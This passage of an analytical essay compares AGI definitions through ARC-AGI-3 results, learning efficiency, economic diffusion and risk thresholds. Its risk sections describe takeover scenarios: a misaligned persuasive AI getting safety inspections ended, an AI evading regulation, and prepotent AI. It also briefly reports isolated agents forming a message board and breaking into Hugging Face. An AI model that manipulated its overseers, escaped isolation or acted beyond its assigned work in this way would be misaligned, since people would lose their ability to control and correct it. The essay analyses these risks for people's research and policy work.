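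Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the first counts for one-fifteenth of the score and the last for five-fifteenths. The score for a game also cannot exceed the combined weight of the levels the AI completed, so very quick play on the early levels cannot make up for failing the later ones. Suppose an AI completes the first four levels of a game:

| Level | Weight | Human baseline | AI's actions | Level score |
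|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/15 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 2 | 2/15 | 12 | 15 | 64% |
| 3 | 3/15 | 20 | 40 | 25% |
| 4 | 4/15 | 30 | 60 | 25% |
| 5 | 5/15 | 50 | Not completed | 0% |

Its score for the game is (1 × 100% + 2 × 64% + 3 × 25% + 4 × 25%) / 15, or about 27%. A system that slowly works out most of a game can therefore still get a low score. The final result is the average over all the games.

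The human baseline is more demanding than it sounds. ARC Prize had ten members of the public try each game and accepted a game if at least two of them completed it. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among only the people who finished it, or the higher of the two middle counts if the number of finishers was even. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that some people solved each one, not that a typical person can solve them all. OpenAI estimated from the published game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

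### From below 1% to 100%

ARC Prize keeps 25 easier games public as a demonstration and tests commercial models on 55 that it does not publish. At release, the best model on the unpublished games was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with 0.5%. Newer models did little better that spring. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 also stayed below 1%. The scores then rose quickly:

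| Date | System | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

The September figures are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation released the December figures on December 4, and Faisal (2026) reports them in *ARC Prize 2026*. ARC Prize's *Results* gives only one number for each model and does not name the harness. Its 97.7% for Fable 5.2 is presumably not from the standard harness, since the model's standard-harness score was 81.2%.

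Some recent models cannot do this. On the same list, Grok 4.7 scores 10.1% and Inkling 2 Small, a Thinking Machines model that solved 81.7% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, scores 2.6%. Chollet's argument about bought skill would predict a large gap between Inkling 2 Small's two scores, although the games also require exploration, which the puzzles do not.

The foundation also runs a competition for systems that teams build specially for the test. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%, according to Faisal. A separate score of 91.25%, reported in EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026), was for the older grid puzzles.

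### What the harness changed

GPT-6 Astra's two scores differ by 37 percentage points, though the model is the same. The difference lies in what it could remember.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains the problem with the official harness as it stood in July. A reasoning model produces private working before giving a short visible reply with its move, and the harness discarded that working after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol still had its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans and conclusions behind them, so it had to work the game out again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once it exceeded 175,000 characters. A 64-by-64 grid takes at least 4,096 characters, so the record could hold no more than about 42 past screens. In one of the games, a level takes people about 50 actions, so a model matching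 them would have lost the record of its opening moves before the end.

OpenAI turned on two features from its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much output. ARC Prize's Provider Adapter gives Astra the same two features, while its Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes in its visible replies.

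ARC Prize chose the plainer set-up because it gives every company's model identical conditions, and because the foundation believes that a future AGI should be able to cope with them. Its researchers had also seen a specially designed harness, built at Duke University, raise Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but leave it at 0% on another. The harness had in effect supplied a strategy for some games that did not carry over to others.

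Letting a model keep its own reasoning is different from giving it a strategy. The people who set the human baseline remembered why they had made their earlier moves. The Provider Adapter is closer to those conditions, so it gives a fairer comparison with people. The Standard harness is better for comparing different companies' models, though it partly measures how well a model can write notes to itself.

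*OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, from the technology news site TNW, points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two models had used different harnesses. The like-for-like comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%. The article also notes that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with its reasoning turned off, well above its best standard score. But the headline understates the model's contribution. In OpenAI's July experiment, Sol had much the same memory features and reached only 38.3%, even though the games were easier. The adapter could not have taken Astra to 99.9% unless the model itself was also much better than Sol.

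Other harnesses also change how a model approaches the games. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test it against what happened in the game, and use it to plan. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 together scored about 99% on the public games in July, without any change to the models. That figure is somewhat inflated, because the team used Fable to rerun any game on which Opus scored below 80 and kept the better result.

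By September, Astra was doing something similar without being told to. ARC Prize found that Astra invented a compact notation for the objects, rules and planned moves in each game. In another team's harness, where it could run code, Astra wrote small tools for each game, including a maze solver and a program that predicted where guards would move.

### What an action count leaves out

With the Provider Adapter and at its highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. By ARC Prize's chosen measure, it learned the games more efficiently than people do. But Chollet's formula divides by all of a system's relevant knowledge and experience, while an action count covers only what happens once play begins.

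The largest omission is training data. OpenAI trained Astra on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and the score does not account for this. The omission matters less if the text had little to do with the games, because Chollet's formula barely penalises irrelevant knowledge, but it matters a great deal if the training included thousands of similar games, because Astra may then have acquired the skill before the test. ARC Prize tries to prevent this by keeping its test games secret and making them unlike the public ones. But it tests commercial models through an online interface, so it cannot inspect their training data, and the format of the games had been public for more than five months when OpenAI released Astra. The score alone therefore cannot show how much of the improvement came from better learning and how much from practice on similar games.

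As adults, the human testers also had decades of experience, and some had presumably played many video games. Restricting the games to core knowledge is meant to make prior experience irrelevant for both humans and AI systems, but it is hard to establish how far this succeeds for either.

Some researchers try to account for all of a model's training data by training it from scratch. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes training a small model this way in an hour and a half on one graphics card, using only the benchmark's own thousand or so puzzles. The model solved 44% of the public ARC-AGI-1 test puzzles and 7% of those in ARC-AGI-2. Leading commercial models solve 98.5% of ARC-AGI-1, but Vakde considers the test still unsolved as a measure of learning from little data, if large language models and systems trained on masses of synthetic puzzles are excluded. Faisal reports that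 a later model with 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. If training data counts, these results suggest that AI was much further from human efficiency in December 2026 than the scores of 100% imply.

The score also ignores computation, since the action count excludes everything a model does between moves. A system could try a thousand moves in its own simulation of a game, play the best ten, and receive the same score as one that found those ten immediately. Action efficiency therefore can't stand in for computation, although *ARC-AGI-3* presents it as a single measure that stands in for data, time, computation and risk.

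Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers $115 for a session of about nine games, or $12.78 a game, plus $5 for each game they completed. Before those bonuses, Astra cost about 27 times as much as a person. ARC Prize adds that most of the fee paid for people's time, and that the electricity equivalent of the energy a brain uses would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game. Comparing Astra's price with that electricity cost makes Astra look worse than it should, because the price also covers computers, staff and profit.

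Spending more did not reliably produce a higher score. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 38.6% for $48,090 at its medium reasoning setting and 62.7% for $26,098 at its maximum setting, probably because a model that understands a game sooner takes fewer turns, and each turn costs money. Not every approach needs a large budget. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes competition entries that had to complete 120 tasks on $50 of computing.

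Chollet's formula does not include computing power, so an expensive system can still be an efficient learner by his standard. But it does include prior knowledge and experience, so a test that does not count training data measures only part of what he defined.

### Why ARC Prize did not call the result AGI

ARC Prize did not endorse OpenAI's suggestion that AGI may have arrived with Astra. Knoop, quoted by TNW, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

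When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove a system was AGI. After Astra's result, it explained that the games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals, whereas the real world is more complex and often leaves people to decide what is worth doing. It called Astra meaningful progress towards generalisation and a step change in capability. It is now working on a test of whether AI can come up with new ideas, which raises the question of whether it is changing its criteria as systems come closer to meeting them.

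The foundation's caution follows from its definition of AGI as the ability to acquire *any* skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Fifty-five games can show that a system learns one kind of thing quickly, but people also learn to speak a language, repair an engine, calm an angry customer and run a business, and ARC-AGI-3 tests none of these. Nobody has measured how many hours of practice an AI needs to learn most human skills, or how that compares with how many a person needs.

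Chollet wrote in 2019 that a good benchmark needs statistical evidence of how well success on it predicts success at real tasks. The first evidence about Astra was mixed. According to TNW, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that Astra did better than the model it replaced on long knowledge-work tasks but worse on a benchmark of economically weighted tasks.

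## Whether economic impact requires efficient learning

Efficiency-based and impact-based definitions would cover the same AI systems if every efficient learner changed the economy and no other system did. Neither condition holds for technology in general. A technology can have both properties, either one alone, or neither, and each of these cases either exists or clearly could.

| | Large economic impact | Little economic impact |
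|---|---|---|
| Learns as efficiently as a person | An AI that can learn any job, once firms use it widely (possible) | The same AI, if its makers keep it in a laboratory (possible) |
| Does not | Farm machinery (real) | OpenAI Five (real) |

Farm machinery doesn't learn, but it took over work that most American workers once did. OpenAI Five needed a huge amount of practice to master one video game, and it had little effect on the economy. No AI system clearly belonged in the top row by December 2026, but human history is a partial precedent. People a thousand years ago could presumably learn about as well as people today, but the world economy grew by less than 0.3% a year. Their descendants, whose brains were much the same, built modern industry.

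The farm-machinery case does not settle the question for AI, because a harvester does only one kind of work. OpenAI's definition requires AI to do most paid work, and some other impact-based definitions require nearly all of it. Researchers disagree about whether AI could do that much without learning on the job.

### The case that workers must learn on the job

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argued that economic impact does require efficient learning, in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (June 2025). Patel had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, pick out clips to post and co-write essays. These are short, self-contained tasks that involve only language, so they should suit a language model, but he rated the results five out of ten. He thought the main problem was that the models never got better at the work. His human editors had become very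 good by noticing small things about what the audience liked and what he wanted, while a model started each session with the same abilities it had at release.

Users can give a model longer instructions, but Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by letting each student play once, sending them away when they make a mistake, and writing notes on their mistakes for the next student. Nobody would learn to play from these notes, however good they became.

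He did find that models learned within a session. After he rewrote a few bad paragraphs, the model's next suggestions were good, but it lost what it had learned once the session ended. Automatic summaries only partly solved this. Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code would often undo an improvement from earlier in the session because the summary had left out the reason for it.

Patel therefore rejected the idea that large companies make little use of AI because their managers resist change. He thought that if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have disappeared, even if developers had kept collecting training data. Models would have done many parts of a job fairly well, but firms would still have needed employees who could build up an understanding of the work.

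Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later started Safe Superintelligence, made a related argument to Patel in the November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*. He was puzzled that models did so well on hard tests but had so little economic effect. One of his explanations compares two students. The first practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the second practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the second would probably have the better career. Sutskever thinks AI models resemble the first student, because developers train them on every programming problem they can find and then generate more. He suspects that developers also design training with the public tests in mind, which would raise scores more than usefulness.

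Sutskever also thinks the term "AGI" sets the wrong goal. By that standard, he says, "a human being is not an AGI", because each person lacks a huge amount of knowledge and relies on continuing to learn. He would rather build something like a superintelligent 15-year-old, an eager student who knows little but can become a programmer or a doctor. Patel contrasts this with the fully trained worker that OpenAI's charter seems to describe, and Sutskever accepts the contrast.

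Such a learner would fail most tests of paid work on the day of its release. Anyone who uses a definition based on potential impact therefore has to decide whether the jobs a system "could do" include those it could do after six months of practice. If those jobs don't count, the most economically important system ever built might not qualify until it had worked for some time.

AI that learns on the job could eventually have a very large impact. Patel points out that copies of one model could work in different jobs and pool what they learned, which people cannot do, until a single model knew every job in the economy. Sutskever thought rapid economic growth was likely, but said it was hard to know how rapid, because the world is big and different parts of it move at different speeds. In a later essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel expected companies to release partial versions of on-the-job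 learning first, and thought the human-level version might take another five to ten years.

### The case for training once and copying

Two Anthropic researchers, Trenton Bricken and Sholto Douglas, had told Patel the opposite. Bricken said that even if AI progress stalled completely, he would expect AI to take over white-collar tasks within five years, because the work is so valuable and data on it is so easy to collect.

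This argument relies on the fact that a trained model can be copied. Every accountant has to learn accountancy separately, but a company can train one model and run as many copies as it has chips for. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, replying to Patel's essay, called this "learn once deploy many". He expected AI to fully automate AI research before it could learn on the job as well as the best humans.

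Whether the approach pays depends on how many people do the same work. Suppose collecting the data and training a model for one kind of work costs $1 billion, and each copy saves an employer $20,000 a year compared with a human worker.

| Where the skill is useful | Workers replaced | Saving per year | Time to recover $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large occupation | 2,000,000 | $40 billion | 9 days |
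| A small occupation | 5,000 | $100 million | 10 years |
| One firm's own procedures | 20 | $400,000 | 2,500 years |

The large occupation is worth automating even if rule changes force the developer to spend the $1 billion again every year. The firm's own procedures are not worth automating at a cost near $1 billion. If a more efficient learner reduced the cost to $1 million, the developer would recover it in four days from the small occupation and in two and a half years from the single firm.

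An inefficient learner could therefore have an enormous impact if most wages pay for skills that many people use in much the same way. It would have less impact if most jobs are valuable mainly because the worker knows a particular employer, as Patel believes. His own editors are an extreme case, since nobody else needs to know exactly what he likes. Patel doesn't estimate how much paid work is of each kind, and neither does Bricken in the passage Patel quotes.

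The answer also depends on the definition, since the case for requiring efficient learning is stronger when the threshold is higher. A developer might reach the charter's threshold of "most" work by automating only large occupations, but not Davidson's threshold of all cognitive tasks, which include rare ones that would never repay a billion dollars of training. A growth threshold could also be hard to reach without efficient learning if a few tasks that still needed people held back the whole economy. However, in the most extreme scenario in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), growth reaches 15% a year with AI doing slightly less than half of today's cognitive work.

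Patel returned to the subject in an essay reposted as *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He observed that AI companies were buying custom practice environments to teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He argued that if models will soon learn such things for themselves, this training is pointless, and if they won't, AGI is not imminent. He added that people don't have to rehearse every piece of software they might use.

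That is a good argument against calling such a model AGI under an efficiency definition, but it is less persuasive about economic impact. A company that can recover its training costs in nine days has good reason to spend the money, even if a better learner makes the method obsolete a year later.

Greenblatt also doubted that learning was the main obstacle. In mid-2025, AI agents could not match what a programmer did in three hours. That is little time to learn on the job, so he thought the agents usually failed because they were confused or bad at acting on their own. He suspected that some simple additional training would have solved Patel's podcasting problems. He thought AI systems differed from people only in degree, being worse at judging their own work and learning less from each example. Sutskever had also emphasised self-assessment, giving the example of a teenager learning to drive,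 who can immediately sense how badly it is going without a teacher's score and is ready after about ten hours.

Greenblatt thought that an AI that matched the best human learners would have an immediate and dramatic effect. He estimated that a human brain performs about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and he expected developers to soon use 10²⁷ in a single training run. That is more than 3,000 times as many, so a system that learned as much as a person from the same amount of computation would become far more capable than any person. He concluded that AI would either remain a less efficient learner or need more computation than a brain to learn the same thing.

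### What the results of 2026 support

An AI system can apparently learn unfamiliar games efficiently and still be unable to do most freelance work. With a harness that preserved its reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra beat the human baseline on nearly all of ARC-AGI-3's levels, but it completed only about a fifth of the projects on the Remote Labor Index.

Efficient learning in general may still be enough for economic impact. The ARC-AGI-3 score does not account for Astra's training data. The games also have clear goals, whereas a freelance architect has to work out what the client would like, and may not find out until the design is finished.

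The Index's projects are self-contained, so it mostly measures the skill a worker brings to a job, whereas Patel was concerned with how much a worker improves after starting. Astra's result on the Index therefore does not show that it failed because it could not learn on the job. An AI could do badly on the Index but improve quickly if an employer kept it on, or do well and be no better after a year of work.

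The rise in the Index gives some support to Bricken's side. The best score rose more than sixteenfold in just over a year, although changes to the harness account for part of the rise. The test does not give an AI months on the job to improve, so developers greatly increased the share of these projects that AI could complete without that kind of learning. The rise does not contradict Patel's estimate, which described what would happen if AI progress stopped.

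Comparing models does not help much either. Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher than Astra on the Index and on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness. Being a better learner may have helped it with the projects, or Anthropic may have built a better model overall two months later.

Patel described a more suitable test, in which an employer would take on an AI video editor and check after six months whether it understood the channel, its audience and the host's preferences as well as a human editor would by then. Researchers could do this with several AI systems and several new employees and compare how much each improved per month. Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's work could not measure this improvement, because each model had only one attempt at each task.

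### Competence and coordination

Even an AI that could do any one job might change the economy less than its test scores suggest, because organisations, rather than people working alone, produce much of the economy's output. In *Organizing Intelligence*, a Google DeepMind paper, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) model an economy in which people and AI systems form competing firms. They stress that the results are scenarios that follow from their assumptions, not forecasts.

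The model separates competence, which determines how much a firm of a given size produces, from coordination, which determines how well output per worker holds up as the firm grows. In their example, each coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and each writer scores the reverse. Competence is the harmonic mean of a firm's average scores in the two skills:

competence = 2 / (1/coding + 1/writing)

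A coder who scores 9 in coding and 1 in writing has a competence of 2 / (1/9 + 1/1), or 1.8, because weak writing holds the coder back. Paired with a writer who has the reverse scores, the coder is part of a team that averages 5 in each skill, so the team's competence is 5. An AI that scored 3 in both skills would beat either person alone but lose to the pair. Imas and colleagues call this combination of uneven abilities "mosaic intelligence". It means an AI can outperform the average individual on every benchmark and still be less productive than a well-chosen team.

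According to 新智元's *0裁员，专家工资先降30%！DeepMind联创推演AI第一刀* (2026), a Chinese report on the work, the researchers also gave 100 people questions in six fields, including mathematics, science and culture. A person's score in one field hardly predicted their score in another, and pairs with complementary strengths did 32% better than random pairs. The lack of correlation is surprising, since psychologists usually find that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The pairs' results support the idea that teams benefit from varied abilities, but they do not show how such teams compare with AI.

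Coordination determines the size at which a firm produces the most per worker. If *c* is the average coordination score of the firm's members, the best size in the example is

best size = 1.75 / (1 − *c*) − 1

At the coders' and writers' score of 0.75, output per worker peaks at a firm size of six. The best size rises to 34 at a score of 0.95 and 174 at 0.99. At a score of 1 or more, no size is best, and above 1 a bigger firm always produces more per worker. Imas and colleagues admit that the exact formula is somewhat arbitrary, so these sizes only illustrate how a small improvement in coordination can have a large effect once the score is close to 1.

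They use the two abilities, competence and coordination, to define stages of AI. "Minimal AGI" at least matches the average person working alone in both. When it arrives in the example, all fourteen people keep their jobs, but the wages of coders and writers fall by 30% because firms can copy the AI cheaply. If AI then becomes better than every person at both tasks but no better at coordinating, those wages fall to less than a tenth of their original level, while the best size for an all-AI firm stays at about seven copies. If AI instead crosses the coordination threshold with only modest task skills, one giant AI firm takes over the larger of the example's two markets. Artificial superintelligence exceeds every person at both tasks and in coordination, and also crosses the threshold.

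Jobs can disappear suddenly even before AI reaches that threshold. In one version of the example, people will not work for less than it costs to run a copy of the AI. All twelve coders and writers keep working as AI coordination improves from 0.80 to about 0.85, at which point all-AI firms become cheaper and all twelve lose their jobs. Someone watching employment figures would have little warning. Imas expects AI's effects to appear in wages before they appear in employment or market structure.

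The paper gives poor coordination as a reason AI has changed the economy so little. It cites tests in which teams of AI agents failed at 41–87% of their tasks, and others in which adding agents worsened performance on step-by-step planning by 39–70%. It also mentions the agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had set up a message board, and 700 took part in the intrusion. Imas and colleagues treat this as a failure of coordination because the agents did not carry out their assigned work. The incident could equally suggest that AI agents can already cooperate in large numbers, though not reliably on what their operators want.

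The model's example doesn't include learning efficiency. The copies have fixed abilities, and firms pay only to run each one. The model therefore assumes that a developer can train a system once and copy it, so it can't be used to test whether that would work. Given that assumption, the model implies that the impact would still depend on how well the copies cooperated.

### The pace of diffusion

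Kapoor and Narayanan put more weight on factors outside the AI system. In *AGI is not a milestone*, they argue that AI's economic effects will take decades, as those of electricity and computers did, because companies first have to develop useful products, train staff and reorganise work, and governments have to adapt laws. Even the industrial revolution produced average growth of less than 3% a year, and it was remarkable because that growth continued for decades.

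They also imagine a much better version of o3, a model OpenAI released in 2025, that can find any information online and run any code it needs, but cannot learn from experience and gains new skills only when its developers retrain it. It would be superhuman at chess by downloading a chess program. They think it would arguably count as AGI under some common definitions, but would probably fail badly at many real tasks. Even so, they expect AI to have transformative effects long before it resembles people in every respect. They therefore agree with Bricken that impact does not require humanlike learning, but expect that impact to take decades rather than five years.

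Ordinary growth figures for 2025 fit their view, but also fit Patel's view that the models of the time could not replace employees and the DeepMind model's prediction that AI with poor coordination changes little. The figures therefore do not help decide between these explanations.

In November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan restated their position with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but still argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They also describe a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Astra's results fit that description, since software can score a game automatically but people have to judge a freelance project.

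Efficient learning might speed up diffusion. Cotra and Narayanan, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, discuss how a product such as a self-driving car has to fail in real conditions before it can learn from those failures. This takes time, and people may not want to be the test subjects. A system that became reliable after ten failures would get through this stage much sooner than one that needed ten thousand. A good learner could also adapt to a firm's existing way of working, as a new employee does, and spare the firm some of the reorganisation that slowed the adoption of earlier technologies. Kapoor and Narayanan are extremely sceptical of AI agents sold as drop-in replacements for workers, but a system that learned as Sutskever describes would be closer to such a replacement than the agents they had seen.

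Quick learning would not remove every delay. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the cost of automating work is falling faster than the cost of checking it, so that checking, rather than intelligence, limits growth. On GDPval, for example, experts took far longer to review GPT-5's work than the model took to produce it. Even if an AI had learned the task from a single example, an expert would still have to review its work, at least until it had a record that an employer or insurer would trust.

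## Which definition matters for risk

Preventing harm from AI requires a threshold that systems will cross while there is still time to act. Impact-based definitions may not provide one, because slow diffusion can hold back a system's economic effects without making the system less dangerous. Efficiency-based definitions don't depend on diffusion, but a system can do serious damage with skills it learned inefficiently.

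### The point of no return

In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo argues that the most important date for anyone working on AI risk is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk. This point comes before the catastrophe and could be the day a developer deploys a dangerous system or finishes training it. It could also come years earlier if weaker systems have already done lasting damage. Kokotajlo expects people to lose influence gradually rather than on a single day.

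The rest of the argument is about timing. Faster economic growth would follow some time after AI gained the abilities that cause it. The point of no return would also follow some time after AI gained certain abilities, but these may be different abilities and the delay may be shorter. If *c* is the date when the relevant abilities exist and *d* is the delay before they take effect, the point of no return comes first whenever

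*c*(no return) + *d*(no return) < *c*(growth) + *d*(growth)

Kokotajlo thinks that anyone who expects the two to coincide has to show that both the abilities and the delays are closely related.

He gives several reasons why the point of no return might come first. The skills needed to win a political struggle or a war may be easier to develop than those needed to speed up the whole economy. An AI that costs $1 million a day to run is too expensive to replace office workers but could still advise a political faction. Economic change may also take longer than conquest, since new products need factories and customers, whereas Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. An AI with harmful aims might not need to conquer anything. If its developer's safety method had failed, it would only have to help persuade the authorities that the method had worked, a claim many respected people would probably already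 be making.

An invented timeline shows how far apart the dates could be:

| Year | Event | World growth |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | A developer builds an AI that is better than any person at political persuasion. It costs $1 million a day, so few firms use it. | 3% |
| 4 | The AI, whose aims differ from its developer's, persuades the government to end safety inspections. Nobody is able to restore them later. | 3% |
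| 6 | The cost falls to $100 a day. Growth would reach 30% if every firm that could profit from the AI used it. | 3% |
| 9 | Firms have reorganised enough for growth to reach Nadella's benchmark. | 10% |
| 11 | Adoption is nearly complete. | 30% |

The point of no return is in year 4. A government that waited for 10% growth would act five years too late. Cotra's definition of transformative AI disregards slow adoption, but the AI would not meet it until year 6. Kokotajlo says in the forum version of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* that her definition is much better than waiting for world output to double in a single year.

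The order could also be reversed. If the AI had become so persuasive only in year 12, unusual growth would have given three years' warning. Kokotajlo accepts that the point of no return may come when growth accelerates or years afterward. He concludes that growth is an unreliable guide to when people will lose control, although he thinks they will probably lose it before growth accelerates.

### Growth as a warning

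The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expects growth to give more warning. He uses it to define the speed of "takeoff", advanced AI's rise from little influence on the world to overwhelming influence. According to AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had classified takeoffs by their length, from minutes or days to decades or centuries, but the criteria for when one had occurred were usually ambiguous. Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year. Doubling in four years requires average growth of about 19% a year.

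Christiano expects a slow takeoff because a weaker version of a powerful AI should be easier to build and have almost as large an impact. The economy would then already be changing rapidly when the most dangerous systems arrived. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, expects growth to stay at around 5% a year until AI suddenly kills everyone. Christiano's criterion would then never be met, and people watching growth would have had no warning.

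Even steady progress in AI could produce a sudden change in growth. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, an online discussion of the criterion, considers an economy in which AI can replace people completely, so world output is the sum of what people and AI produce. In the table, people produce 100 every year, and AI output grows by a constant factor each year.

| Year | World output if AI output triples yearly | Growth | World output if AI output rises tenfold yearly | Growth |
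|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 101 | | 100 | |
| 1 | 104 | 2% | 100 | 0% |
| 2 | 111 | 7% | 100 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 133 | 20% | 101 | 1% |
| 4 | 200 | 50% | 113 | 11% |
| 5 | 400 | 100% | 225 | 100% |

If AI output triples every year, world output almost doubles in the first four years, and a little ordinary growth in human output would complete the doubling. This just meets Christiano's criterion for a slow takeoff, and officials see two or three years of strange growth figures before output doubles in a single year. If AI output rises tenfold every year, the takeoff is fast. The only clear warning is a single year of 11% growth, which statisticians would report some time after the year ended.

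One objection to Kokotajlo's argument is that GDP, although imperfect, is concrete and easy to measure. Kokotajlo replies that an imprecise definition of the right thing is better than a precise definition of the wrong one. He would judge a takeoff by conditions before the point of no return, such as whether smaller failures have given people a chance to learn, how many different developers and kinds of AI there are, and how worried people are. These conditions are closer to what matters for safety than GDP is, but people could easily disagree about them.

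Another objection is that AI can be useful in many more ways than it can cause a catastrophe, so growth should accelerate somewhat first. Kokotajlo answers that raising growth noticeably might require automating perhaps 30% of human tasks, and that by then AI might also be able to do one of the few things that would end human control. The 30% is only an illustration, and neither side has a good way to estimate how many tasks a takeover would require. Kokotajlo is more sympathetic to using the stock market value of the leading AI projects, since investors can respond to future profits before they appear in GDP.

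Christiano remained unconvinced. In a comment on the forum version, Kokotajlo reports that Christiano expects AI products to have much shorter development cycles than earlier products, so firms could deploy one generation and speed up the economy in the months or years before a substantially better one arrived. If he is right, the delay in the invented timeline would be shorter, but the AI's high initial cost would still keep it out of most workplaces until year 6.

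Kokotajlo points out that European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, although growth in world output did not really pick up until around 1850. However, population growth had already sped up in some of the conquering countries. Britain's population grew by about 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700, compared with 0.14% over the previous five centuries, so British figures would have given an earlier warning than world output. Spain also conquered much of the Americas, but its figures would not have helped much, since its population growth rose only from 0.11% to 0.13%.

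Regulation could make growth even less informative. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* considers whether governments might stop AI from changing industries such as housing and medicine. Very capable AI could then exist for years without making most people richer, though researchers might still use it to work on AI safety. Yudkowsky's more pessimistic version, which Kokotajlo added to his essay, is that regulation might hold back AI's economic effects until AI became powerful enough to get around the rules, by which time it could be too late to control it.

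### Prepotent AI

An impact-based definition can include loss of control directly. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, call an AI system or technology "prepotent" if deploying it would change the Earth in a way that is

- at least as significant as everything humanity has done to the Earth so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions
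- unstoppable, in the sense that no group of people alive at the time could stop or reverse the change, even if they all agreed to try.

"AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety" defines prepotent AI as AI whose deployment would transform the world at least as much as humanity has, and in a way humanity could not stop or reverse. The paper treats the first condition as roughly equivalent to Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI. The second condition makes prepotent AI a subset of transformative AI. People who could redirect the change but not stop it would still be facing a prepotent system.

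Prepotence does not require AGI. Critch and Krueger name three abilities, any of which might be enough to make an AI prepotent. The AI might do science and engineering better than the world's leading experts combined, copy itself and consume resources faster than people could respond, or manipulate nations into handing over control of their resources. They compare the second ability to that of a virus, which can kill a much more intelligent animal by getting past its immune system. Critch describes prepotence as a weaker property than human-level AI, but one sufficient to pose a substantial risk to human existence.

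A prepotent system could leave humans alive, but Critch and Krueger call it "misaligned" if deploying it would create conditions in which humans could not survive. They argue that this is a serious danger because people need a narrow range of temperatures, breathable air, clean water and complex food, while machines can work on Mars or under the sea. A large, unstoppable change to the Earth could easily remove one of these conditions unless the system's makers had taken great care to preserve them.

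AI has to become transformative before or at the same time as it becomes prepotent, and prepotent before or at the same time as it becomes misaligned in this sense. A system can also move from one category to the next after deployment. If AI becomes transformative first, people may still be able to reverse its effects, so they have until it becomes prepotent to act. But all three could happen on the same day, in which case recognising transformative AI would give no warning.

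Prepotence therefore describes the danger better than growth does, but it is much harder to test. Nobody can safely deploy a system to find out whether humanity can stop it, and Critch and Krueger list failure to recognise prepotence before deployment as one way a catastrophe could begin. The definition also does not specify how much people may sacrifice to stop a system. If every hospital and power station depended on an AI, switching it off might mean accepting millions of deaths. Some would call that AI unstoppable, while others would say people could stop it but chose not to.

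### Automating AI research

Many arguments about risk depend on AI's ability to automate AI research. An AI that can design better AI may speed up the development of its successor, which may in turn speed up the development of the next system. Developers could then move from a harmless system to a dangerous one before most firms had adopted the first.

Suppose firms take two years to adopt a new AI system widely. A developer releases the first generation of a system and uses it to help build the second, which takes 12 months. Each later generation takes half as long as the one before, so the next three take 6, 3 and 1.5 months. The developer finishes the fifth generation after 22.5 months, before the first has had its full effect on the economy. If every generation had taken 12 months, the developer would have finished only the third by the end of the two years. Development time may not keep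 halving, because experiments need chips and some take a long time to run however good the researcher is.

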